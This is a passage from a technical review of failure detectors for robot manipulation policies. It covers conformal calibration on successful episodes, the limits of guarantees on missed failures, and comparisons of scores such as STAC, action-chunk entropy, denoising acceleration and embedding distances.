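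The main text defines the per-step threshold as a quantile, but the appendix defines it as the mean score at each step plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple comes from the normal distribution (1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%), so each level has a different threshold even with ten episodes. However, the per-step rate is correct only if the scores at each step are normally distributed, which conformal prediction does not assume.

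### A band for a score that only rises

Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold in STAC, the detector that adds up differences between successive predictions, with their time-varying band. They compared this version with the original on four Robomimic tasks, each under normal conditions and with a camera that moved during the episode.

The band detected failures earlier than the constant threshold in all eight settings. On the ring-and-peg task under normal conditions, the average detection time fell from step 352 to step 119, while an average attempt took 151 steps. With the constant threshold, detection came after the average completion time in every setting, by which point an operator could have seen without a monitor that the robot was taking too long. With the band, detection came before the average completion time in six of the eight settings.

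The effect on accuracy was mixed. Xu and colleagues report weighted accuracy, a weighted average of the share of failures that are flagged and the share of successes that are not. The weights are the policy's success rate and failure rate, respectively. With the band, weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three. It rose from 0.38 to 0.76 on the ring-and-peg task but fell from 0.26 to 0.05 on the task of moving a can with the shifted camera. Averaged over the eight settings, it is 0.43 for both thresholds. Xu and colleagues count 13 of 16 comparisons in favour of the band, and eight of those 13 are comparisons of detection time.

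In FIPER, by contrast, the band flagged more failures than the constant threshold, but no earlier. The difference probably comes from how the two methods add up their scores. STAC's running sum is always highest at the end of an episode, so a constant threshold has to be as high as the final value in normal episodes. FIPER sums scores only over a window of recent predictions, so the sum can fall again and may reach a constant threshold at any stage. The case for a band is therefore strongest when the score can only rise during an episode.

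### Episodes of different length and speed

A band compares step 100 of a new episode with step 100 of past ones, which is informative only if the robot has usually reached about the same stage by then. Xu and colleagues report an average completion time of 151 steps on the ring-and-peg task, with a standard deviation of 20. When the robot has to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, the average is 480 steps and the standard deviation is 88. In the chair-pushing task of Römer and colleagues, episodes average 8 predictions, and the longest has 22.

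Short episodes have no scores at late steps. A designer can compute the mean from only the episodes still running, which makes the late thresholds depend on a few slow successes, or pad finished episodes with their last score, which makes the late thresholds mostly reflect robots that have already finished. The guarantee holds either way as long as the same rule applies to part B and to new episodes, because D is still one number per episode. But the late thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and failed episodes spend much of their time at these late steps because they tend to run until the time limit. The designer also has to decide in advance how to handle steps beyond the longest episode in part A.

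Differences in speed can cause false alarms even when all episodes have the same length. Römer and colleagues give the example of a policy that grasps an object only on the second attempt, which delays everything after it. Suppose the ring policy loses 40 steps this way. At step 100, the arm is still carrying the ring, but the band is set for insertion scores. If carrying normally produces higher scores than insertion, a healthy episode may trigger an alarm.

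The guarantee still holds if second attempts are as common in the calibration set as in later use. However, episodes with second attempts have a high D, which raises q and widens the band at every step, so the detector misses more failures. If second attempts become more common after calibration, the false-alarm rate can rise above α. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks that the robot can complete with different timings.

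The threshold could also depend on the stage of the task instead of elapsed time, for example with one level before the gripper closes and another afterwards. The rank proof would still hold, since D can be the largest excess over any threshold shape fixed in advance. The detector would need a reliable way to recognise the stage, which may be hardest in episodes that are going wrong.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, returned to a constant threshold because they considered step-by-step comparison with the calibration episodes unreliable when the robot's speed changes. Their score measures how much small perturbations to pi-0.5's weights change its predicted actions. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the objects' positions, their appearance or the surrounding scene, which can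 make the robot work faster or slower.

For each suite of ten tasks, they calibrated on 50 successes under the original conditions, five per task, with α = 5%. The threshold is the second-highest of the 50 maxima, and they applied it unchanged to the altered tasks. They argue for a constant threshold but report no experiment comparing it with a band. Their calibration set does support the choice, because the ten tasks reach their grasps and placements at different steps, so a mean curve over all of them might match none of them well.

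A constant threshold removes the dependence on timing, but it does not restore the guarantee under altered conditions. A moved object or a new background can still raise the scores of successful episodes above those in the calibration set. Lee and Har limit their claim to successful episodes under the original conditions.

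## What calibration on successful episodes cannot guarantee

Whether the threshold is constant or follows a band, calibration on successful episodes limits a single conditional probability:

P(alarm | success) ≤ α

Calibration on successful episodes does not bound the miss rate, P(no alarm | failure), or establish how likely an alarm is to be real, P(failure | alarm).

At α = 5%, at least 95% of successful episodes finish without an alarm. This does not mean that an alarm indicates a failure "with 95% confidence", a common misreading that people also make with significance tests. If the score were a random number, the detector would raise an alarm in about 5% of successful episodes and 5% of failed ones. With a policy that fails 30% of the time, only 30% of alarms would then come from failed episodes.

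A low false-alarm rate makes a warning likely to signal a real failure only if failures are common enough, a condition Agia and colleagues omit when they make this claim. On one of their tasks, STAC would raise about seven false alarms in a hundred episodes under familiar conditions, and only two of those episodes would actually fail.

### Why no limit on misses follows

The argument has four steps:

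1. The score and its threshold depend only on successful episodes.
2. Those episodes could be exactly the same whatever the policy's failures were like, so they put no restriction on how failures score.
3. The data therefore cannot exclude a failure mode whose scores have the same distribution as those of successes.
4. Such a failure triggers an alarm as often as a success does, which is at most a fraction α of the time. The detector misses it with probability at least 1 − α.

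If the policy fails only in this way, the miss rate at α = 5% is at least 95%. Any upper limit on the miss rate that holds for all policies must therefore be at least 95%. If some failures score below every success, the detector misses all of those failures, so the limit must be above 95%. Collecting more successes determines the false-alarm rate more precisely but doesn't change step 2.

A failed episode must differ from a successful one somewhere, or the two would have the same label, but the argument only requires that the difference not affect the score. A designer can avoid the conclusion by assuming that failures raise the score by a certain amount. This assumption may be reasonable for a dropped ring, which changes the camera image, but testing it requires failed episodes.

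### A smooth placement of the wrong object

When the robot smoothly puts the round ring on the peg instead of the square one, successive predictions agree, so STAC's running sum grows as it does in a success. A score for unfamiliar images might rise if the training data contained no round rings. But if the policy follows instructions and has learned to place both rings, its calibration set includes successes in which the instruction asked for the round ring. A score computed without the instruction can't distinguish the wrong placement from those successes, and step 3 holds exactly.

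Agia and colleagues tested STAC on a similar failure. Two mobile robot arms had to lay a cover over an object, which the researchers had moved beyond the positions in the demonstrations. The policy placed the cover in the wrong spot without visible hesitation and succeeded in only 3% of episodes. They set STAC's threshold using 50 successful episodes at α = 5%.

The researchers tried three measures of the difference between successive predictions. Over the familiar and altered episodes together, two of them flagged 6% of failures and raised an alarm in 5% and 7% of successes, so a failure was about as likely to trigger an alarm as a success. The third flagged 12% of failures and 7% of successes. On another task, closing a box, unfamiliar box sizes made the policy erratic, and the third measure flagged 99% of those failures and 6% of successes with the same calibration procedure. Detection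 differed because the kind of failure differed, and the calibration set contained no information about that.

### The case for using only successes

Developers have practical reasons to calibrate only on successes. Xu and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling a comprehensive set of failures is slow, expensive and sometimes infeasible, and that a classifier trained on some failures may not recognise others. They cite an earlier project that had to collect about 2,000 attempts on a real robot. Römer and colleagues add that deliberately producing failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings. Developers already collect successes when they test a policy before deployment. Limiting false alarms is also useful in itself, because operators won't keep using a monitor that constantly interrupts successful runs.

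The effort of collecting failures is a weaker reason to calibrate only on successes when a policy fails often, because the same tests produce both. At the 28% success rate of pi-0.5 on RoboLab, the roughly 68 attempts needed for 19 successes also yield about 49 failures. Collecting those failures takes no extra attempts, and someone must label them anyway to identify the successes. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, 20 attempts yield only one failure, so the argument is much stronger. Limited variety is a problem in both cases, since even 49 failures recorded at one table may not include a single wrong ring.

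### What the guarantee for Sentinel leaves out

STAC is one half of Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues propose. The other half is a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress from video. Sentinel raises an alarm when either half does. The paper lists what its proof does not cover:

- **Missed failures.** The proof does not guarantee that STAC detects any. Agia and colleagues say that such a guarantee would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions.
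- **Successes under unfamiliar conditions.** These may trigger alarms more often than α allows.
- **The combined monitor.** The proof covers only STAC, because the vision-language model is a black box without a calibrated limit of its own.
- **One particular calibration set.** The limit holds on average over many sets.

The third exclusion matters a great deal on the cover task, where adding the vision-language model raised the share of failures flagged from 12% to 88% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 11%. That model flagged 85% of failures on its own, so nearly all of the detection came from the part of the detector without a guarantee. Agia and colleagues also warn that their two categories, erratic failures and failures of progress, may not cover every failure.

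### Limiting misses with recorded failures

The rank proof also holds when the calibration episodes are failures instead of successes. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to limit the miss rate of a warning system. For a failure score, the method takes the highest score from each of m failed episodes and an accepted miss rate β. It sets the threshold at the j-th smallest of these maxima, where j is (m + 1)β rounded down, and raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold.

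If the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the detector misses it with probability at most j/(m + 1), which is at most β. With 19 recorded failures and β = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of their 19 maxima, so the detector misses the new failure only if the new failure's maximum is the lowest of all 20.

Since j has to be at least 1, the method needs

m ≥ 1/β − 1

failures, the same minimum as for successes. With fewer, the only way to keep the guarantee is to raise an alarm in every episode. The version that Luo and colleagues prove has a slightly looser bound and needs a few more failures. They recommend about 1.5/β − 1, or 29 for β = 5%.

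They also prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can achieve a false-alarm rate below 1 − (m + 1)β. With nine failures and β = 5%, a user must therefore accept false alarms in at least half of successes.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded grasps of synthetic objects, scoring each grasp with a neural network's predicted probability of success. At β = 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. At β = 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. Recording more grasps, however many, would not have brought both rates to 5% or below with this score. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, because a score with no information about failure can meet a limit on misses only by raising an alarm on almost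 every grasp.

Successful episodes still help reduce false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports quadcopter tests with 25 unsafe flights, enough for a miss-rate limit of 1/26, or 3.8%. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without raising this limit. The method uses all 25 unsafe flights both to build the detector and to calibrate it. A random forest, the standard classifier used for comparison, had to set aside ten of them for calibration, which raises its lowest possible limit to 1/11, or 9.1%.

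### Failures from the same mix

Because the bound uses only failures, it still holds if failures become more or less frequent overall. But the recorded failures must come from the same distribution as those that occur in deployment. Failures that a researcher stages by knocking the ring out of the gripper are unlikely to meet this condition.

Suppose the 19 recorded failures are all slips and tilted placements, and wrong-ring placements later make up 20% of failures. If the detector misses all the wrong-ring placements, the limit on its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. Luo and colleagues respond to a change in distribution by collecting new data, which they consider practical because the method needs only tens of failures. But the robot has to fail in the new way several times before the detector can be calibrated for it.

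The limit on the miss rate is an average over all failures, so even if the mix of failure modes does not change, a detector with a 5% miss rate may miss every instance of a mode that makes up 5% of failures. If that mode injures people, the user would need a separate limit for it, which requires at least 19 examples of that mode alone for β = 5%.

### Bounds that hold for one trained predictor

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict failures, and they bound its errors. They take the policy as fixed and assume that the environments, such as arrangements of obstacles, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each episode is one data point, labelled by its outcome. An alarm on a failed episode counts as correct only if it comes before the failure.

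Their guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory applies to a probability distribution over the network's weights. Farid and colleagues fit an initial distribution, the prior, on one set of episodes and then adjust it on N others. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of those N episodes, the expected share of wrong predictions is at most

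training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/ρ)) / (2N)],

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the prior. The second term shows why the method needs so much data. Even if the distribution does not move at all, so that KL = 0, the term is 19.5 percentage points for N = 100 and ρ = 1%, and 2.2 points for N = 10,000.

Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound on a drone avoiding obstacles. For a robot arm lifting mugs, they used 5,000 and 5,000. In further simulated environments, the measured error stayed below the bound in every setting:

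| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Bound on wrong predictions | Measured in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, obstacles placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, extra obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong as often as the policy fails. The bounds are below that rate in all five settings, so they are informative, though least so for the best policy. On real hardware, the predictor caught all 11 crashes in 30 drone trials. With the middle mug policy, it was wrong in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%), slightly above the bound. Thirty trials are too few to show that the bound was violated, and the bound applies to the simulated distribution, which real camera images may not match.

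Minimizing total error is a poor goal when failures are rare. In a simplified example, Farid and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure if failures make up 12.5% or less of episodes. They therefore derive separate bounds on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. How tight these bounds are depends on the number of episodes in the rarer class. They acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large sample. Ten thousand episodes of such a policy would contain about ten failures.

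The large sample provides a guarantee for the predictor the user has, whereas the conformal limit is an average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues use a general-purpose inequality to calculate that a guarantee for one fixed warning rule requires ln(1/ρ)/(2β²) failures, or about 600 for β = 5% and 95% confidence. If the failures are independent and the threshold is the lowest of their maximum scores, 59 are enough, by the same calculation as for successes. A user who already has a good score can therefore get a guarantee for one calibration set without thousands of episodes. Farid and colleagues need that many because they fit a network to the same data that provides the bound.

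### Retraining the policy or redefining success

All of these guarantees apply to a fixed policy. Retraining changes how the arm moves, which changes the camera images and the scores of both successful and failed episodes. If a score uses the policy's internal activations, even its scale may change. The old threshold may still work, but it is no longer guaranteed to, and the user has to run the new policy to collect new calibration episodes.

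A detector's miss rate can even rise when the policy improves. Suppose the old policy fails in 100 of 1,000 episodes, with 95 slips that the detector always catches and 5 wrong-ring placements that it always misses. The miss rate is 5%. If retraining eliminates 80 of the slips, the detector still misses 5 failures, but now out of 20, so the miss rate is 25%. A guarantee that the miss rate is at most 5% would then be false, although the robot fails less often.

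Changing the definition of success alters the guarantee even if the robot behaves as before. Suppose a user calibrates at α = 5% on the placement task from *MolmoB0T*, counting an episode as a success if it meets the goal condition at any step. If the user then requires the condition to hold at the last step, the success rate falls from 28.4% to 14.7%. In the worst case, all the false alarms occur in episodes that still count as successes, so the old threshold only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% × 28.4/14.7, or 9.7%. Loosening the definition is riskier because it adds successes that the calibration set never included, and the detector might raise an alarm in all of them.

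Recalibrating for a new definition of success takes less work than recalibrating for a new policy. A user who has kept the recordings of every attempt, including the failures, can relabel the episodes and recompute the threshold without running the robot again, provided that enough episodes remain in the class used for calibration.

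## Failure scores from the actions a policy predicts

Calibration on successes cannot limit missed failures, so how many failures a detector catches depends on its score. One family of scores uses only the actions that the policy predicts, on the premise that a failing policy's actions vary or conflict more than usual.

With a diffusion or flow-matching policy, a detector can sample many action chunks for the same observation and measure how much they differ, most simply by their variance. It can also compare successive chunks over the future steps they share to see whether the plan changed when new images arrived.

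### Comparing successive predictions with STAC

STAC makes the second kind of check. Agia and colleagues reason that a chunk is a good plan only if the scene develops as the training data would suggest. If it does, the next prediction should resemble the part of the old one that the robot has not yet executed. If the ring has slipped out of the gripper, the new observation leads the policy to predict actions that diverge from the old ones.

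Since two sampled chunks can differ even when nothing is wrong, STAC compares whole batches. With chunks of H = 16 actions, of which the robot executes H′ = 8, it works as follows:

1. Sample B chunks at step t and keep actions 8 to 15 of each.
2. After the robot has executed eight actions, sample B chunks from the new observation and keep the first eight actions of each. Both batches now describe the same eight future steps.
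3. Compute a statistical distance D between the batches.
4. Add D to a running sum and raise an alarm when the sum exceeds the threshold.

The distance can be the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of chunks within each batch with their similarity across batches. If x and x′ are chunks from the old batch and y and y′ are chunks from the new one, then

D = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y), where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β).

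The similarity k is 1 for identical chunks and approaches 0 for very different ones, and β sets how quickly it falls. Agia and colleagues also tried two versions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which required estimating a probability density from each batch. They used 256 samples on tasks that allow many different solutions and 32 on the others, and they left out the command that opens or closes the gripper.

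The running sum makes STAC sensitive to small inconsistencies that persist, such as jitter, as well as to single large ones.

### Results for STAC alone

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies and compared it with other scores, including the variance of the sampled action chunks. Both scores used thresholds set at α = 5%. The table combines results from familiar and altered conditions in simulation. The real-world chair-pushing test had ten successes and ten failures.

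| Task and main kind of failure | Failures flagged by STAC | Successes with a STAC alarm | Failures flagged by variance | Successes with a variance alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic motion | 99% | 6% | 26% | 4% |
| Closing a box, lack of progress | 65% | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| Covering an object, cover in the wrong place | 12% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Pushing a real chair, chair turns away | 80% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

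STAC flagged more failures than the variance did on every task. On the cover task, the variance raised alarms in almost a quarter of successes and in none of the failures.

On PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Its margin over other scores was not always large. On the box task with erratic failures, STAC classified 96% of episodes correctly, and a score based on the policy's training error classified 94%. This second score adds noise to a sampled chunk and measures the policy network's error in predicting that noise, which is the error it was trained to minimise.

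STAC's detection rate also depends on how often the robot replans. With 16-action chunks on PushT, it flagged 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions before replanning, 78% when it executed four and 61% when it executed two. Agia and colleagues explain that the scene changes little within two actions, so successive predictions are similar even in an episode that is going wrong. If the robot executes the whole chunk before replanning, successive predictions don't overlap and STAC can't compare them.

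### Action-chunk entropy

The action-chunk entropy in FIPER needs no overlap because it uses only the samples for one observation. Römer and colleagues designed it for tasks with several valid solutions, where they expect the samples to form a few tight groups. High variance is normal in these tasks, but samples scattered between the groups are a warning sign.

The detector converts each sampled chunk into a series of gripper positions in space. For each future step, it divides the region that the samples occupy into cells. The cell size in each dimension is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration episodes. If p_c is the share of samples in cell c, the entropy at that step is

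E = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c,

and the score is the sum of E over all H steps of the chunk. The entropy is 0 if all samples are in one cell and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two. It cannot exceed log₂ B, which is 5 bits for a batch of 32.

Römer and colleagues treat the future steps separately because the number of cells for whole chunks would grow exponentially with chunk length, and filling them would take far too many samples.

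### An example with two valid grasps

Suppose the gripper can approach the ring from the left or the right. This example uses only its sideways position at one future step, which is −10 cm for the left approach and +10 cm for the right. The policy draws 32 samples, and the cells are 2.5 cm wide. β is small enough that k is close to 1 for samples on the same side and close to 0 for samples on opposite sides. The variance and entropy below are for the later of two successive predictions, and all values are approximate.

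| Successive predictions | Variance (cm²) | Entropy (bits) | STAC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half left and half right, both times | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Half left and half right, then all left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All left, then all right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread evenly from −10 to +10 cm, both times | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| All towards the wrong ring, both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either grasp would work in the first row, yet the variance is three times as high as in the fourth row, where most samples would take the gripper to a place with nothing to grasp. Entropy ranks these two cases correctly. STAC is 0 for both because the distribution does not change between predictions.

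The second row shows a healthy robot that has started to move left, which rules out the right-hand approach. STAC counts this commitment as an inconsistency. One commitment adds only 0.5 to an episode's running sum, so a threshold can allow for it and still detect the change of sides in the third row. But a task with many choices contains many commitments, and the threshold has to rise with them.

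The third row shows a simple form of jitter. Each prediction is sharp, so the entropy is 0, and only STAC detects the conflict between predictions. Neither score rises in the last row.

### Entropy and STAC on five tasks

Römer and colleagues compared the two scores on five tasks, using recorded episodes from Agia and colleagues for PushT and chair pushing. The figures are averages over nominal levels from 90% to 99%.

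| Task | Failures flagged by STAC | Successes with a STAC alarm | Failures flagged by entropy | Successes with an entropy alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 9% | 14% | 76% | 46% |
| Stacking blocks | 35% | 4% | 84% | 39% |
| PushT | 49% | 7% | 99% | 57% |
| Folding a rope | 69% | 36% | 100% | 36% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Average | 52% | 17% | 92% | 44% |

Entropy flagged far more failures than STAC but also interrupted far more successful runs. Its balanced accuracy was 74%, against 68% for STAC. Part of the contrast between the columns arises because entropy used a per-step quantile, which is more sensitive than STAC's constant threshold. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's low detection on the first three tasks to those tasks having many valid solutions. In the stacking task, for example, the robot can arrange the blocks in six ways.

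That explanation does not fully explain the result on PushT, where Agia and colleagues reported that STAC flagged 95% of failures. An important difference is that Römer and colleagues summed STAC's distances over the last 15 predictions instead of the whole episode. In their tests, summing over the whole episode could increase accuracy, but it detected failures much later. They concluded that such a sum detects failures mainly because failed episodes last longer.

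This effect could be strong in their PushT data. Episodes lasted 31 predictions on average, with a limit of 38, and about a third succeeded. If every failure ran to the limit, the successes averaged about 18 predictions, less than half the limit.

### The cost of drawing many samples

STAC and action-chunk entropy both need a batch of chunks at every prediction, although the robot executes only one. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a GPU can generate the batch in parallel. But when Xu and colleagues timed STAC with 256 samples for FAIL-Detect, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a learned score.

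A robot that replans every 0.53 seconds, like the one in the ring example, executes almost three chunks in 1.45 seconds. It must either wait for the detector or receive an alarm about a situation that has already passed.

Smaller batches take less compute but still slow down large policies. In *SAFE*'s experiments, drawing ten samples instead of one slowed pi-0 by a factor of 1.52 and pi-0-FAST by a factor of 2.21. A smaller batch also gives a rougher estimate of the action distribution. Agia and colleagues found that tasks with more valid solutions needed larger batches, so sampling takes the most compute on tasks where a single sample is least informative.

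### Signals from one forward pass

A robot could avoid this extra computation if it could detect failures from the action chunk it already computes. ActProbe, a detector from 2026, does this using the error between overlapping chunks and the magnitude of the new chunk.

The magnitude of the actions could help detect stalls. If the actions are movements, a stalled arm's chunks agree with one another but are unusually small. The overlap error compares single samples, so it has the weakness that STAC's batches are meant to avoid. In the first row of the grasp example, two successive samples are on opposite sides half of the time, so the error is often 20 cm even though nothing is wrong.

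Agia and colleagues tested a less strict version, which compares the chunk the robot is executing with the closest of many new samples. In the erratic-failure test with unfamiliar box sizes, it flagged every failure but also 73% of successes.

Flow-matching policies offer another signal in the way they generate a chunk. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measure how much the path from noise to chunk bends. At a point x on this path and flow time u, the ideal velocity is

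v = (m − x)/(1 − u),

where m is the average of all the chunks that could still result from that point. If only one chunk is possible, m never moves, and the path is a straight line at constant velocity. If several are possible, m shifts as the path gets closer to one of them, which changes the velocity. The score, which they call denoising acceleration, compares these changes with the velocity itself over the first p steps of the path:

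accel = p · Σ‖vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁‖ / Σ‖vᵢ‖.

At constant speed, a straight path scores 0 and a path with a single right-angle turn scores about 1.41. The policy already computes all the velocities, so the score needs no extra samples or training.

To check that bending reflects uncertainty, Rao and colleagues drew several chunks for each observation and measured how far apart they were. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between this spread and the acceleration ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. For pi-0.5, it was 0.54 on LIBERO and 0.38 on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. Leaving out the last part of the path usually raised the correlation, because dividing by 1 − u magnifies small errors as u approaches 1.

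This check also points to a weakness. When there are two valid grasps, the samples are widely spread and the path bends a lot, since it first heads for a point between the grasps and then turns towards one. Rao and colleagues observed such bends in pi-0.5 near contact with an object, when the gripper could plausibly close immediately or slightly later. Their proof that bending increases with uncertainty holds only on average and for small uncertainties.

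### Detection rates for the flow path

For failure detection, Rao and colleagues add up only the part of the score z that exceeds its usual level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ₀ − c).

Here μ₀ is the typical score in successful episodes and c is a margin that absorbs small fluctuations. The sum keeps growing if the score stays high but shrinks again after a brief spike. Each of the eight combinations of policy and benchmark has a constant threshold, set at α = 10% from the maximum of S in each of 50 successful episodes. The estimates of μ₀ and c come from the same 50 episodes. The rank proof does not strictly allow this, but fitting two numbers probably makes little difference.

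They gave the other detectors the same cumulative sum and a budget of 32 samples, or 32 training episodes for those that need training. The table shows the share of failures flagged:

| Score | pi-0.5 on LIBERO | pi-0.5 on RoboCasa | Average of eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 85% | 49% | 66% |
| STAC | 90% | 6% | 60% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 85% | 30% | 55% |
| SAFE, trained on labelled failures | 80% | 83% | 68% |

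STAC scored 6% on RoboCasa because pi-0.5 executed each action chunk in full before predicting again, which left STAC no overlapping predictions to compare. Excluding this setting, STAC and denoising acceleration both average 68%. This suggests that denoising acceleration is about as good as STAC, and it also works with replanning schedules that STAC cannot handle. The comparison reports detection rates at a target false-alarm rate of 10%, but not the false-alarm rate each detector had in the test, so small differences between the scores mean little.

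Rao and colleagues illustrate the method with an episode in which the robot grasps a pitcher and drops it at about the 21st chunk. The acceleration looks normal until the drop, then rises sharply, and the alarm follows several chunks later, so in this case the score detects a failure that has already begun. The score also depends on how well the policy is trained. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA they describe as severely undertrained on LIBERO, the detector flagged only 53% of failures, perhaps because the learned velocities are irregular even when nothing is wrong.

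### Disagreement between trained models

Sample variance, entropy and denoising acceleration can all increase because a task has several valid solutions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They use a small ensemble of M flow-matching models trained on the same data and measure how much the models' velocities differ.

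If all the models have learned that the ring can be grasped from either side, each produces widely spread samples, but their velocities agree and the score is low. If the observation is unlike the training data, nothing forces the models to extrapolate in the same way, and their velocities diverge. The score for a pair of models i and j is

average over the path of [u/(1 − u)] · ‖vᵢ(x) − vⱼ(x)‖²,

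where x moves along the path that model i generates. The detector averages this over all ordered pairs of models and over a few starting noise samples. The weight u/(1 − u) comes from a theorem which shows that, for ideal velocity fields, the weighted difference equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of chunks. It makes disagreement late in the path count most. The weight is 1 halfway along the path and 9 when 90% of the path is complete.

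In simulated and real tests, the method's overall accuracy at detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than existing methods'. The researchers also used the score to choose tasks and starting positions for new human demonstrations. After fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations, average success on three real tasks was 47% with this selection and 39% without it.

The score requires more computation than denoising acceleration. Each model generates its own path, and all M models compute a velocity at every point on each path, so each flow step requires M² velocity computations per noise sample. With three models, that is nine instead of one. The score also requires training and storing the ensemble, which is a considerable burden if each member is a complete VLA.

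### When the policy is consistently wrong

The premise that failing policies produce inconsistent actions holds for only some failures. Agia and colleagues tested it by changing the box and cover tasks so that most failures came from lack of progress. STAC flagged 44% of failures over the two tasks combined, compared with 99% when the failures were mostly erratic.

The two tasks differ because a policy that makes no progress does not always act consistently. On the box task, STAC flagged 61% of failures under altered conditions, after an average of 9 seconds in episodes of up to 24 seconds. Many of these policies evidently produced conflicting predictions while they made no progress. On the cover task, the policy typically let go of the cover before reaching the object, and it did so smoothly.

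VLAs can also make consistent errors by misinterpreting an instruction. In one RoboCasa episode that Rao and colleagues describe, the robot had to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and the acceleration stayed low throughout. They attribute the error to the vision-language part of the model, which interprets the instruction before the flow-matching part generates any motion. Drawing more samples is unlikely to reveal such an error, because the samples all follow from the same interpretation. An ensemble would help only if its members interpreted the instruction differently.

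These scores can also miss failures caused by small errors. Rao and colleagues found that their detector missed failures in tasks that require precision, such as pressing a small microwave button or fitting a lid on a blender. An error large enough to make the robot miss the button may be no larger than the normal variation between chunks.

Successful episodes can also contain inconsistent actions, which can trigger false alarms. Many of the false alarms that Rao and colleagues examined came from episodes in which the robot stalled or needed several attempts to pick up a fallen object before completing the task.

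Agia and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing successes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, from the calibration data. This keeps STAC sensitive to jitter, but if a robot often succeeds with some jitter, STAC may raise more alarms than α allows.

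## Failure scores from unfamiliar observations

A policy that misreads its situation can consistently plan the wrong motion, in which case scores computed from its actions stay low. Other scores use the policy's observations, which consist of camera images and the robot's joint states. These scores are based on the premise that an observation unlike those in successful episodes suggests the robot has left the course of a successful attempt. For example, few successful episodes include a ring lying on the table under a closed gripper.

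Xu and colleagues adopt a strong version of this premise: because the training data consist of successes, they treat every failed episode as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. But a robot can fail in familiar surroundings and succeed in unfamiliar ones.

### Embeddings instead of pixels

Most detectors compare embeddings rather than pixels, because a shadow or a small change in lighting alters thousands of pixels without affecting the task, while a ring that has slipped by a centimetre may alter only a few. The policy's image encoder compresses each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, before the policy predicts actions. In the rope-folding task used to test FIPER, an image has 230,400 numbers and its embedding has 512.

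Römer and colleagues tried both inputs for FIPER, and embeddings worked much better. They give two reasons. The encoder is trained together with the policy, so it tends to filter out details that don't matter for the actions. It also provides useful features from the start, so the detector can learn from a few dozen episodes.

However, the encoder may filter out too much. If every demonstration contains the same square ring, the ring's shape never helps predict the actions, so a round ring may get almost the same embedding. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem with scores learned from the image embedding combined with the robot's state. These scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made less use of the images.

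### Distances to stored embeddings

The simplest score stores the embeddings e₁, …, e_N from successful episodes and measures how far a new embedding e is from the nearest one:

score = minᵢ ‖e − eᵢ‖.

This needs no training but gives every dimension the same importance. The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of the data into account:

score = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the stored embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between e and the mean. The detector only has to store μ and Σ, but the formula assumes that familiar embeddings form a single cloud. Suppose that one dimension is near −10 when the gripper is open and near +10 when it is closed. The mean is then about 0, so a value of 0 gets the lowest possible score even if it never occurs in a successful episode. The nearest-neighbour distance would be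 about 10.

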